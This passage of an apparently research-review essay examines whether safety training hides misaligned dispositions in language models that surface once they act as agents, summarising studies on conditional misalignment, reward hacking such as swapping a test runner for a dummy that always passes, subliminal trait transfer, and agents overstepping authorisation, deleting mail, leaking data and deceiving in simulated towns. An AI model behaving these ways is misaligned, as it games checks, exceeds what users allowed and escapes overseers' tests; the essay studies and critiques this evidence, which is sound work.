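The remaining remedy changes the request instead of the answer. Writing insecure code is not malicious if the user wants it to teach a class about security. The 2025 team had found no emergent misalignment in models trained on such requests. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training, then added similar classroom language to their test questions. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with that language and almost never without it. GPT-4o gave them only 0.3% of the time with it.

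Inoculation prompting does this with one fixed instruction, which developers add to every bad example during training and leave out afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used the technique in training its Claude models. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model could then misbehave under innocent instructions, such as one telling it to be a maximally truth-seeking AI. These instructions had no such effect on the original model.

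In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculating models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying brought this close to zero in nine of ten models. Adding the instruction back at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back.

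These results varied a lot between training runs. A harmless instruction to be funny when roleplaying produced the persona 90% of the time in some models and never in others, though all were trained the same way. With a different inoculation instruction, only the instruction itself and close paraphrases of it worked as cues. So it is hard to predict which cue will matter, especially for a tester who does not know what was in the training data.

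### Where the effect shrank

Most of these experiments trained a model on text another model wrote. When companies use reinforcement learning, the model usually learns from its own outputs, often including its written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both features using trivia questions with confidently wrong answers and an inoculation instruction that they later reused as the cue.

When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers instead of another model's, its rate of misaligned answers under the cue fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. The same change lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 2.1%, but the rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B barely changed, from 16.1% to 15.1%. Including written reasoning brought DeepSeek's rate down to 3.1% and did not lower Qwen's. The largest proportional drop came in the classroom experiment, where GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the classroom wording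 8.0% of the time after training on insecure code written by Claude, and none after training on its own code.

Conditional misalignment is therefore probably weaker in real training than the most striking figures suggest, and how much weaker seems to depend on the model. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself.

Their experiments also differ from the situation that the concealment premise describes. The experimenters introduced the bad behaviour deliberately, so the results can't show how often companies' models acquire it by accident. The models answered questions and had nothing to steal or control. The cues were topics and formats, and none involved power. If Dubiński and colleagues are right, autonomy or authority would work as a cue only if the bad training examples had also involved it. Coding tasks that a model can cheat on are a likely source of such examples,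 since they already give the model tools and files to work with. By the same reasoning, we have less cause to expect models to react specially to a company bank account.

### Misbehaviour from data that looks harmless

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* that removing bad examples before training may not be enough to avoid these problems, because advice that is right in one context can be wrong in another. For example, keeping research data so that others can check the results is good practice, but keeping the private data of an app's users may not be.

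Researchers fine-tuned four small open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on sets of 1,000 harmless questions and answers. One set covered choosing farm animals by sex, which is normal in farming. The models then answered questions about people, such as fairness at work. Between 0.6% and 3.4% of their answers were misaligned before the training, and between 29.2% and 51.1% afterwards. Training on appropriate data sharing raised the share of misaligned answers about privacy from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. Training on factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, had a smaller effect on safety advice, which was already poor in the Llama models.

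The damage stayed mostly within the related topic. On the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, the models gave misaligned answers at most 2% of the time. Adding general safety data did not reliably help, even at four times the amount of training data, but 50 good examples from the affected topic returned the privacy rate to its original level. A developer therefore needs little data to fix the problem, but has to know which topic is affected.

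Bakman and colleagues also propose a mechanism. A model represents each question as a long list of numbers, h, which it multiplies by its weights, W, to get hW. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW, the result changes by hΔW, so the results for questions with similar h change in similar ways, even if one question is about cattle and the other about employees. This is a simplification, because in a real network h also changes during training. To test the mechanism, the researchers measured the average change for the training questions and applied it to the original model as it answered the sensitive ones. This produced more misaligned answers than a random change did. When they altered training so that the model represented the two kinds of question less similarly, misalignment fell in most cases.

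Each sensitive question was built to resemble a training question, which makes the effect more likely to appear. Rewording the privacy questions reduced misaligned answers but left them well above the original rate. A smaller test used 391 real examples from Dolly, a public dataset, that asked the model to pick the best or worst of several options. Training on these made answers about fairness between groups of people worse than training on 391 random examples from the same dataset. These results show that a general chat test can miss a problem that a chat test on the right topic would find, but they don't show whether agents would behave differently, because all the tests were in chat.

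*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* tests a model as an agent. The model still leaked information in about a quarter of simulated scenarios after harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process or lowering its priority, were filtered out of its training examples. Since filtering removed whole steps, the remaining steps may still have carried some trace of the plan they belonged to, but the experiment did not establish how. The model that wrote the examples also mattered. Training on examples from Google's Gemini that were harmless from the outset led to leaks in 15.5% of scenarios, compared with 11.0% for similar examples from Claude, even though both models had the same tasks and instructions.

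The same study's general safety tests, covering toxic language, gender bias, false beliefs and dangerous knowledge, got worse by about the same amount in every fine-tuned version. One version, trained on a public set of tool-use examples, leaked in only 7.3% of scenarios. A developer using only the general tests would have had no reason to prefer it to the version that leaked in a quarter of scenarios. This supports the concealment premise more directly than the fish recipes do, because the misconduct was something an agent did. But the evidence comes from one model, and each scenario used a single prompt, so different wording might have changed the rates.

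### What survives when the reward points the other way

In these experiments, the good training competed with bad or unsuitable examples, but it can also compete with a later reward for misbehaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution. It required the model to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The last two rules made it easy to check how much of the training stuck. The researchers trained the model on documents about the rules, then on example answers, and then by reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded answers consistent with the constitution.

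The original model refused every plain harmful request but gave harmful answers to 8% of those rewritten as maths problems, a conditional weakness that the experimenters had not planted. Character training reduced this weakness, but it improved the models' conduct mainly in settings like those used in the training. The trained models cheated less on short text tasks with an exploitable scoring rule, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful". On realistic coding tasks, where the model works through several steps with tools, they cheated about as often as the original. In simulated agent scenarios, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original.

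The team then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as maths and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of the maths versions and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps, the rates differed little. When the researchers kept rewarding the character-trained models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, they still gave harmful answers to 65% of the maths versions. A model trained without the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly, so the rule does not explain the delay.

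The old rules were still present, however. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued in their written reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. In one example, a model described a shiv as "just a small weapon". Some of the character also survived outside the rewarded behaviour. The preference for cheese mostly lasted, although the preference for America often faded. Lying barely rose in the character-trained models, while it rose in the original.

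In a separate experiment, the team rewarded the models for reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting how a task is graded. The character-trained models learned to do this on coding tasks but still cheated about half as often as the original model on the short text tasks. Under both kinds of reward, extreme misbehaviour like that of the insecure-code models stayed near zero throughout. These results come from one fairly small model and one character-training run per constitution, and the rewards were deliberately artificial.

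In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov reached a similar result with two larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. They rewarded the models in many coding environments that could be cheated in different ways. GPT-OSS learned, for example, to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on new tasks, particularly coding tasks and those where it was obvious how to score. But the researchers found almost no wider misbehaviour in conversation or on agentic tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Broader misalignment did not follow even when they told the models that cheating was evil and then rewarded it anyway.

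The same two models did become broadly misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov think varied practice taught the models a collection of tricks instead of a new character. They add that their training may have been too weak or too concentrated on software. They also describe an earlier attempt by others that reliably produced cheating in open models but only sometimes wider misbehaviour.

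Their results limit what could be hidden behind a clean chat record. A model that has learned to cheat on coding tasks may cheat wherever it can see a score, which few ordinary conversations have. It need not also want to harm its users. But Dubiński's models looked clean on standard questions and failed when the same questions came in a coding format, so that format would be a useful further check on models that have learned to cheat.

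### A buffer, or only a filter

If safety training worked like a biological buffer, it would suppress many tendencies at once without removing them, and some new condition would lift the suppression. Models that looked alike in chat would then misbehave in different ways, depending on the tendencies each had before safety training. Gupta and colleagues measured an internal refusal signal that tended to weaken when models had tools. That signal could be part of such a buffer, but not all of it.

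Selection can make variation look hidden even when there is no buffer, as the yeast experiments on Hsp90 showed. Suppose a developer builds many candidate models whose tendencies to misbehave in chat and as agents both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. The developer keeps the 10% that behave best in chat. On average, these models are 1.75 standard deviations better than the typical candidate in chat but only about 0.5 better as agents. The standard deviation among the kept models falls to 0.41 of its original value in chat but only to 0.96 as agents.

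Developers rarely have so many candidates, but the effect appears even with three. If they choose the best of three, it is on average about 0.85 standard deviations better than a typical candidate in chat and 0.25 better as an agent.

Testing only the launched model cannot distinguish between these accounts, because they differ about what the model was like earlier. The table gives invented misconduct rates for one launched model and for the same model just before safety training.

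| What happened | Chat, before | Chat, after | Agentic, before | Agentic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training hid the behaviour | 20% | 0.5% | 40% | 40% |
| Safety training removed it | 20% | 0.5% | 40% | 1% |
| Developers chose a model that was already clean in chat | 0.5% | 0.5% | 40% | 40% |

Hiding and selection produce the same final rates, 0.5% in chat and 40% as an agent, so distinguishing them requires the earlier checkpoint. Real cases may combine all three, and each column would then show part of the change.

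Two experiments come close to this comparison, and selection can't explain either result because the researchers followed the same model through training. Dubiński and colleagues' training on 10,000 chat examples after insecure code resembles removal, with a coding prompt in place of an agentic setting. Khursheed and colleagues' character training looks more like hiding, because cheating fell on short text tasks but not on agentic coding. But the two kinds of cheating could also have been separate tendencies, with the training affecting only one of them and suppressing nothing. To support the buffer account, researchers would have to undo the safety training and find that each model's old behaviour in chat returned.

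Researchers would also need more than one model, since a buffer hides differences between models. They could start from one checkpoint, make sixty variants by fine-tuning it on unrelated harmless data, and give all of them the same safety training. Keeping all sixty would rule out selection, much as random picking did for the laboratory yeast lines. If the variants then behaved alike in chat but still differed as much as before when acting as agents, and ranked in the same order, the safety training would be hiding variation.

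Comparing a model with its earlier checkpoints may not isolate the effect of safety training. A model straight out of pretraining can't do most agentic tasks, so it would look harmless because it lacks skill. Developers also often mix safety examples with other training, so there may be no checkpoint from just before safety training. They could instead take one checkpoint that can already use tools and train two copies of it in the same way, except that only one receives the safety examples. Outside researchers could do the same with open models, though their copies would differ from the models companies release.

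## Whether unseen dispositions build up from one model to the next

Even if safety training hides a disposition in one model, the next model may not have it. A hidden gene variant lasts because organisms copy their DNA with very few errors and selection rarely acts on a variant that has no effect. For hidden dispositions to build up, they would have to carry over from one model to the next, and training would have to add new ones faster than the old ones faded. No published study seems to have measured this buildup across one company's successive models, so the evidence comes from small experiments, simulations and arguments.

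### How a disposition could reach the next model

The most direct way for a disposition to pass from one model to the next is through the weights, because a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights. A disposition can survive training aimed at something else, as a planted preference for certain cheeses mostly did in Khursheed's experiments. Laufer and colleagues found that models on Hugging Face often keep their parent's licence, language and task. But developers choose those traits openly, so this is weak evidence about dispositions that nobody has noticed.

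Another route is distillation. Earlier experiments by Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up its teacher's trait from data that never mentions it, such as lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Filtering the teacher's outputs may therefore not block unwanted traits.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether such a trait survives repeated distillation. They fine-tuned a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 90 examples until it named the owl whenever someone asked it to choose an animal. They had it continue 30,000 number sequences, discarded every answer that contained words, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then produced the numbers used to train the next one, and so on for ten generations. Only the first model in each lineage was fine-tuned on text about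 owls.

The first model mentioned owls in every answer. Across three lineages, the rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

Without the default system prompt, which had been present throughout training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but they had not lost the preference. The researchers measured the average difference in internal activity between the owl-trained models and the original model. On all 20 test questions, the tenth-generation models still differed from the original in that direction. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's own internal shift to the original model, the original mentioned owls in about 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. A tester who left out the system prompt would therefore have missed a trait that each model had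 passed to the next.

After the first step, the trait also appeared about 10% less often in each generation than in the one before. The internal measure fell more slowly, and a curve fitted to it implies that half the original level would remain after thirty generations, but ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually disappear. Vo and colleagues also chose two of the three lineages because their first models produced many usable number sequences. Among eight models that all named the owl every time, the share of outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a separate lineage whose first model wrote mostly text, the trait disappeared.

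This route may work only under limited conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the rest fixed. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the prompt. A model that had learned a liking for wolves mentioned them in up to 50% of answers under the training prompt, but in only about 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training. In the original experiments, the teacher and student also had to share a base model or behave very similarly. A newly pretrained model might not meet this condition, although Vo and colleagues cite a later study in which ordinary language carried a trait between models of different designs.

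More serious traits can pass through distillation too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, 2026) found that students can inherit a teacher's misalignment through data that seems harmless. This happened even with on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher only guides it. The choice of data affected how much misalignment the student inherited, but the teacher determined the topics and tasks in which it was strongest. A student might therefore inherit both a bad tendency and the conditions under which it appears.

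Earlier models' text can also reach a new model by accident, because developers collect training data from the web and models write more and more of it. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Vo and colleagues gave a model one of seven traits, including misalignment and flattery of the user, then trained it on its own answers over many rounds. The traits usually held steady or decayed. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. A developer would probably notice the worse writing, so this kind of growth would be hard to hide.

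A disposition could also recur without being inherited. If a developer trains each new model on the same coding exercises with the same flawed scoring rule, each may learn to cheat independently. The disposition would then persist from one generation to the next, but there would be no reason to expect it to grow.

### Corrections that reach only what tests detect

The argument for accumulation is that training changes models in ways nobody intended, and developers correct only the changes that tests detect. If the next model starts from the corrected one, the unwanted changes that remain will increasingly be those that tests miss.

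There is fairly good evidence that training can change dispositions unintentionally and that safety tests can miss differences between models. Harmless web training made the models in Hahm's experiments complete more harmful tasks, and the general safety tests in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* missed large differences in how often models leaked information. The claim that corrections leave undetected changes in place is less secure. Khursheed's character training made models cheat less on short text tasks but not on realistic coding tasks, which fits the claim. But in Dubiński's experiments, later training on ordinary chat removed most of the misbehaviour under a coding prompt without targeting it, so broad training can correct faults that developers have not found.

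Whether the remaining changes build up depends on how much of them each model passes on. Suppose training adds an amount u of unintended change in each generation, a share r of the old change passes to the successor, and testing leads developers to remove a share d of the total. If H is the amount left in one model, the next will have

(1 − d)(rH + u)

and the amount will settle at

H = (1 − d)u / (1 − (1 − d)r)

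The table gives this amount when each generation adds one unit.

| Share removed after testing (d) | Nothing inherited (r = 0) | Half inherited (r = 0.5) | Nine-tenths inherited (r = 0.9) | Everything inherited (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | grows without limit |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

More unintended dispositions remain when developers remove fewer of them, just as more gene variants remain when selection rarely reaches them. But inheritance makes a large difference only for dispositions that testing almost never leads developers to remove. If they remove half of the unintended change in each generation, even perfect inheritance leaves no more than one generation's worth. An average value of d is also misleading. Developers may remove nearly all of the faults that appear in chat and almost none of those that appear only when an agent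 controls money, so the two kinds belong in different rows.

The owl lineages passed on about nine-tenths of the behaviour at each step after the first. If hidden dispositions lasted that well, each generation added one unit and nobody removed any, the total would reach about 6.5 units after ten generations and level off at 10. But each owl model learned only from its predecessor's output, while real models also learn from much other data, which would probably dilute the trait.

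Tests might also favour hidden misconduct. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on agents that modify themselves, argues that testing keeps the variants that are best at appearing safe, so the gap between tested and actual conduct widens with each generation. It cites experiments in which learning to cheat in one domain led models to pretend to be aligned. Those experiments show that training can produce deception, but they don't show that the gap widens over generations.

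*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) sets out a similar idea formally. In one version of the model, an AI's success is the sum of its real usefulness and its skill at deceiving evaluators, which are independent and inherited separately. Evolution then increases both, given the assumption that deception is rewarded. If evaluators instead used criteria that did not depend on human judgement, AIs might still exploit the criteria, but selection would not favour skill at fooling people.

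### Eicher's simulation of imperfect tests

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, examined what happens when developers choose models by their test results and the tests are good but imperfect. In this simulation, a model is a collection of "beliefs", meaning pieces of information that influence its behaviour. Each belief has a test score, which measures how good it looks to an evaluator, and a true value, which measures its actual effect on the world. Eicher drew both from bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation ρ between them. A belief with a positive test score and a negative true value counts as deceptive. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

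1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This is 25% when test scores reveal nothing about true value, about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when the two match perfectly.

Each question in the test activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's result, F, is the average test score of the activated beliefs. The simulation then picks parents for the next generation at random, with probability proportional to e^(βF), so a larger β gives the test more influence. In the simplest version, children are exact copies of their parents. In others, mutation replaces some of a child's beliefs with random ones. True value has no direct influence on which models reproduce, so the simulation assumes that harm is hidden except where it affects the test.

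With ρ at zero, 34.7% of beliefs were deceptive at the end, up from an expected 25%, and with ρ at 1 none were. At 0.8, some deceptive beliefs still became fixed, meaning every model ended up with them, and the number varied between runs. Some get through even a good test because, under the bell curves, a belief whose test score is one standard deviation above average still has a 9% chance of being harmful when ρ is 0.8. At two standard deviations the chance is 0.4%.

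Making the test more influential did not help much. In runs that changed only β, 19% to 21% of beliefs were deceptive at the end, whether selection was weak or strong. Stronger selection mainly made the population settle sooner.

Eicher then replaced the single distribution with a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster of beliefs. On average, the deceptive cluster had the same test score as the benign one but the opposite true value, so selecting models by score could not separate them. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the starting beliefs, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Part of this increase comes from how Eicher counted, because the neutral cluster, which lay close to zero, also contained some harmful beliefs with positive scores. With mutation, strong selection raised test scores well above those of a population without mutation, but the average true value was slightly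 lower than under weak selection.

Eicher also simulated two improvements to the tests. When evaluators kept replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs, average true value fell. When test scores gradually became a better guide to true value, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points, but test results also fell. Eicher thinks that would be costly for a business. Combining both improvements with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points, raised true value and left test results about the same. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so we can't tell whether all three were necessary.

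The simulation supports improving what tests measure over relying on them more heavily. It can't show that hidden dispositions build up in real models, because it assumes much of what is in dispute. In the simulation, child models inherit their parents' beliefs exactly, apart from mutations, and nobody trains a model from scratch. Beliefs act independently of one another, and nobody withdraws a model, however much real-world harm it causes. The simulation also leaves out gradient training, although Eicher treats mutation as a stand-in for fine-tuning.

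### Breeding and hidden traits

Boudry and Friederich base their comparison with domestication on who controls reproduction. People decide which models to build and launch, so AI models count as domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. (A domesticated system need not be safe, because an army could choose models for their lethality.)

They consider whether a clever AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, and reply that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. A truly Darwinian account would need each generation to become slightly more selfish without provoking an effective response from designers, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

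Boudry and Friederich's point is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it is less effective against accumulation. A hidden disposition could accumulate without being selfish or giving a model any advantage, as long as nobody acts against it, and designers might not act because they cannot see it. The point still makes unlimited growth less plausible, because a stronger disposition is more likely to show in ordinary use, and developers could then correct it.

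Before modern genetics, plant breeders sometimes produced poisonous crops, including potatoes, when a dormant gene became active again. Boudry and Friederich use this example to show that people have long bred organisms without understanding how they work, and that such selection was still not blind. The example also shows that a harmful trait can stay hidden in a line that people are deliberately improving.

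Darwin distinguished "methodical" selection, in which breeders pursue a particular trait, from "unconscious" selection, in which they change a breed simply by favouring some individuals. Developers deliberately select models for helpfulness, and in doing so may unconsciously select for whatever else tends to come with it.

Boudry and Friederich also point out that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines, for example, compete on safety, investigate accidents and lose customers after disasters. This pressure works on visible failures, so it could prompt developers to retrain a model after an incident, but it would not affect a disposition that had not yet caused one.

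### Mutation, gradient training and fresh starts

The AI researcher Quintin Pope goes further and rejects evolution as a guide to AI. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) disputes a different claim, that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, but some of its objections apply here. When an animal dies, almost everything it learned is lost and only its genes pass to the next generation, whereas AI training writes what a model learns directly into its weights.

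Pope also argues that modern people are not ancient people moved into new surroundings, because each person grows up and learns in the modern world. On this view, modern and ancient humans are more like two separate training runs than one trained system in two settings. This weakens the comparison with obesity, since the British teenagers born in 2000–02 had developed in the environment that changed their weight, whereas a chat model has usually finished training before a company connects it to a payment system. The comparison with heated fly pupae is weak for the same reason.

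Training also differs from mutation, which occurs regardless of whether the change would help. In gradient training, a program calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error on the training examples, then adjusts all the weights together. Developers who know about a fault can train directly against it instead of waiting for a better variant to appear.

But the direction depends on the examples. If they contain only chat, they affect an agent's conduct in ways nobody chose, much as training on questions about farm animals worsened the answers about people in Bakman's experiments. Pope argues that training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. Good conduct in the training examples therefore provides less protection when an agent's work differs more from those examples.

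The strongest objection to accumulation is probably that developers may train new models from scratch. Pope wrote in 2023 that they do this for each new AI. If they still do so for major new models, the new weights inherit nothing directly from the old ones. But developers also release updated versions built on existing weights, so hidden dispositions could build up over a series of updates and then largely disappear when the developer pretrains a new base model.

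Training a new model from scratch would not rule out inherited dispositions, because the model may still learn from text that older models wrote. Pope thinks that data shapes a model's values much more than architecture does. He also thinks the long-term effects of training models on other models' outputs are less predictable than the immediate ones, though he considers the risks manageable. Boudry and Friederich describe borrowing between companies, which could also dilute a hidden disposition or carry it into models that would not otherwise have had it. Vo and colleagues leave open which would happen to subliminal traits.

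### Which biological assumptions carry over

The assumption that selection acts weakly on traits that do not show applies to AI as well as to genes. It depends only on what the selector can see, so it holds whether developers select like breeders or like natural selection, and whether changes come from mutation or gradient training. It applies less as developers test and train their models as agents, which can reveal dispositions that were hidden before.

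There is less reason to think that new dispositions arise at random. If ten changes of equal size accumulate without loss, they add up to ten times the size of one change when they all go in the same direction, but typically only about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) when their directions are random, because some cancel out. Random changes would therefore mostly make model families differ more, whereas changes in a shared direction could lead most models to misbehave in the same way.

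Developers change models' licence, language and task in such regular ways that Laufer and colleagues could arrange these traits in an order that explained the direction of nearly all typical changes. These changes are visible choices, and nobody has shown that hidden dispositions follow the same pattern, but similar training could push those dispositions the same way in many models.

Steady inheritance has the least support. A gene variant that has no effect keeps its frequency from one generation to the next, apart from chance changes, but the owl preference faded even though nobody selected against it. If each model keeps only half of its predecessor's hidden dispositions, these can never build up to more than about two generations' worth, and what agents reveal will depend mostly on their most recent training.

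## Which parts of autonomy and power reveal behaviour

Autonomy and power could reveal hidden dispositions whether or not these dispositions build up from one model to the next. To test whether they do, researchers need to know which change in the model's situation brings out the behaviour, but gaining autonomy and power involves several changes that usually happen together. The table separates six of them, using the example of an imaginary agent that pays a company's invoices.

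| Condition | What changes for the invoice agent | Disposition that could show |
|---|---|---|
| More available actions | It can send a payment as well as describe one | Making payments it would advise against |
| Longer tasks | It handles a year of invoices instead of one | Dropping an instruction from the first day |
| Real stakes | Money leaves the account | Taking more care, or less, when a loss is real |
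| Less supervision | Nobody reads its records until the end of the year | Acting differently when nobody is likely to check |
| Authority over others | It decides which staff get their expenses back | Favouring or pressuring people who can't overrule it |
| Contact with other agents | It negotiates with suppliers' agents | Copying their conduct or exploiting them |

A tester can ask about any of these conditions in chat but can't create them there. The conditions may also interact. In tadpoles, for example, a new food increased heritable differences among crowded animals and reduced them among uncrowded ones. Ideally, researchers would change one condition at a time and then try combinations, but most studies change several at once.

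### More available actions

Gupta and colleagues came closest to changing only this condition. They gave their agents just five tools for the field in question, such as one that changes a student's grade, and no memory, planning software or long task.

The gap between the models' chat refusals and their tool calls depended partly on the instructions that came with the tools. With neutral instructions, the models made unsafe tool calls on an average of 32% of the requests they had refused in chat. Safety reminders cut that average to 16%, but Gemma's rate fell from 25% to 3% while Mistral's fell only from 25% to 23%. Instructions that encouraged tool use raised Mistral's rate to 49% and lowered Llama's from 37% to 25%. Each of these figures comes from at most 128 requests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The larger ones suggest that tools bring out a tendency common to all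 five models, and that the models differ in how far instructions can restrain it.

*Mind the GAP* found a similar sensitivity in larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Across 17,420 runs, changing the instructions moved the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and 57 in the most affected. Even with safety reminders, models made a forbidden call and then refused in their final message in 219 runs. The study scored the words and tool calls of the same run, so it had no separate chat baseline. In most of its scenarios, looking up sensitive records counted as a violation whatever the model did next, so some of the 219 cases may be models that opened a file and then declined to share it.

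An agent can also exceed its instructions without doing anything that would count as harmful under safety tests. For example, an agent asked which emails could be archived might archive some itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond what a user had asked. They turned these cases, and variations on them, into 286 tasks, each with a list of actions the user had not authorised. The software did not block those actions, but the agent could always finish the task without them. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

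Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and program. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. That overstates the result. Every task came from a known failure and included some pressure to overstep, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. The researchers checked only for the actions on their lists, so they may have missed other unauthorised actions.

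The study had no chat baseline, so it can't show that chat concealed anything. The models did differ, with average rates of overstepping from 15.4% to 23.7%. Chance alone would move a rate based on 1,716 runs by about one point, so some of that difference is real. But every model overstepped often, and the 8.3-point gap between the highest and lowest rates was smaller than the lowest rate itself. This looks more like a response the models share than a hidden fault in a few of them.

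Lack of ability does not explain the pattern either, because combinations that finished more tasks did not overstep more or less often. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Error is harder to rule out, because careless agents would sometimes do too little as well as too much, and the study counted only cases of doing too much.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions in the material (17.6%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that current safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within what the user allowed. The rate also varied with the agent program. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's program and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

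### Longer tasks

A longer task gives a rare tendency more chances to show. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.04% of its actions. It would break the rule at least once in about 1.4% of 35-action tasks and about a third of 1,000-action tasks. The model's disposition is the same in both, just as longer lives produce more cases of a late-onset disease without raising anyone's risk at a given age. Long tasks could also raise the rate per action, for example if an early instruction loses its effect as the task goes on.

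*AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a possible example. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent to her email and told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her much larger real inbox the agent began deleting messages, apparently because the software dropped the instruction when it compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. If so, the larger inbox exposed a memory fault rather than a tendency to disobey, and any model in the same software could have failed in the same way.

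Zhang and colleagues gave each run only five minutes, which is too short to test for effects like these. Even so, Gemini 3.8 Flash often kept exploring when it could have finished. At high effort, it reached the 35-step limit in 22% of its runs. In one of them, it was supposed to find a sales target in its workspace, but searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

The longest controlled experiment ran for 15 days. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had more than 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places, such as the town hall. They had to earn energy to stay alive, and they could pass laws and vote to remove one another. Every town had the same rules, which banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.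 *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post by Emergence AI, the company behind the experiment, gives the number of crimes in each town, meaning completed thefts, punches and arson attacks. The last column of the table shows deceptions that the researchers confirmed against the town's records.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
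| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |

The Grok and Gemini agents both committed about 45 crimes a day, but their totals differed because the Grok agents were all dead after about four days. GPT-5-mini's low total isn't evidence of restraint. Its agents died within a week because they failed to do what they needed to survive, so a missing ability made the model look harmless.

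The long run did little to reveal differences between models. The towns diverged within the first week, and their broad outcomes hardly changed after that. In the mixed town, crime rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but crime may have stopped because the worst offenders had gone. The company's post says that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, and two Gemini agents had committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper traces to individuals. Verdict reports that one agent in this town voted to remove both itself and its partner after the two had turned to arson.

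Emergence, which sells agent systems, ran this study itself and reports only one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each version several times and that the numbers varied but the general pattern held. According to Verdict, Emergence's chief executive argues that agent systems need a separate safety layer based on mathematical proof. The study used cheaper models, not each company's best. A town with a tool for committing arson also resembles a video game, and a model might treat burning down a simulated library very differently from damaging a real company's server.

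Akkil and colleagues did not run a matched chat test. Their results are good evidence that models differ when they act freely for days, but a few questions in chat might have revealed the same differences. They also did not test versions of the models from before agent training, so the differences could have arisen during that training.

### Real stakes

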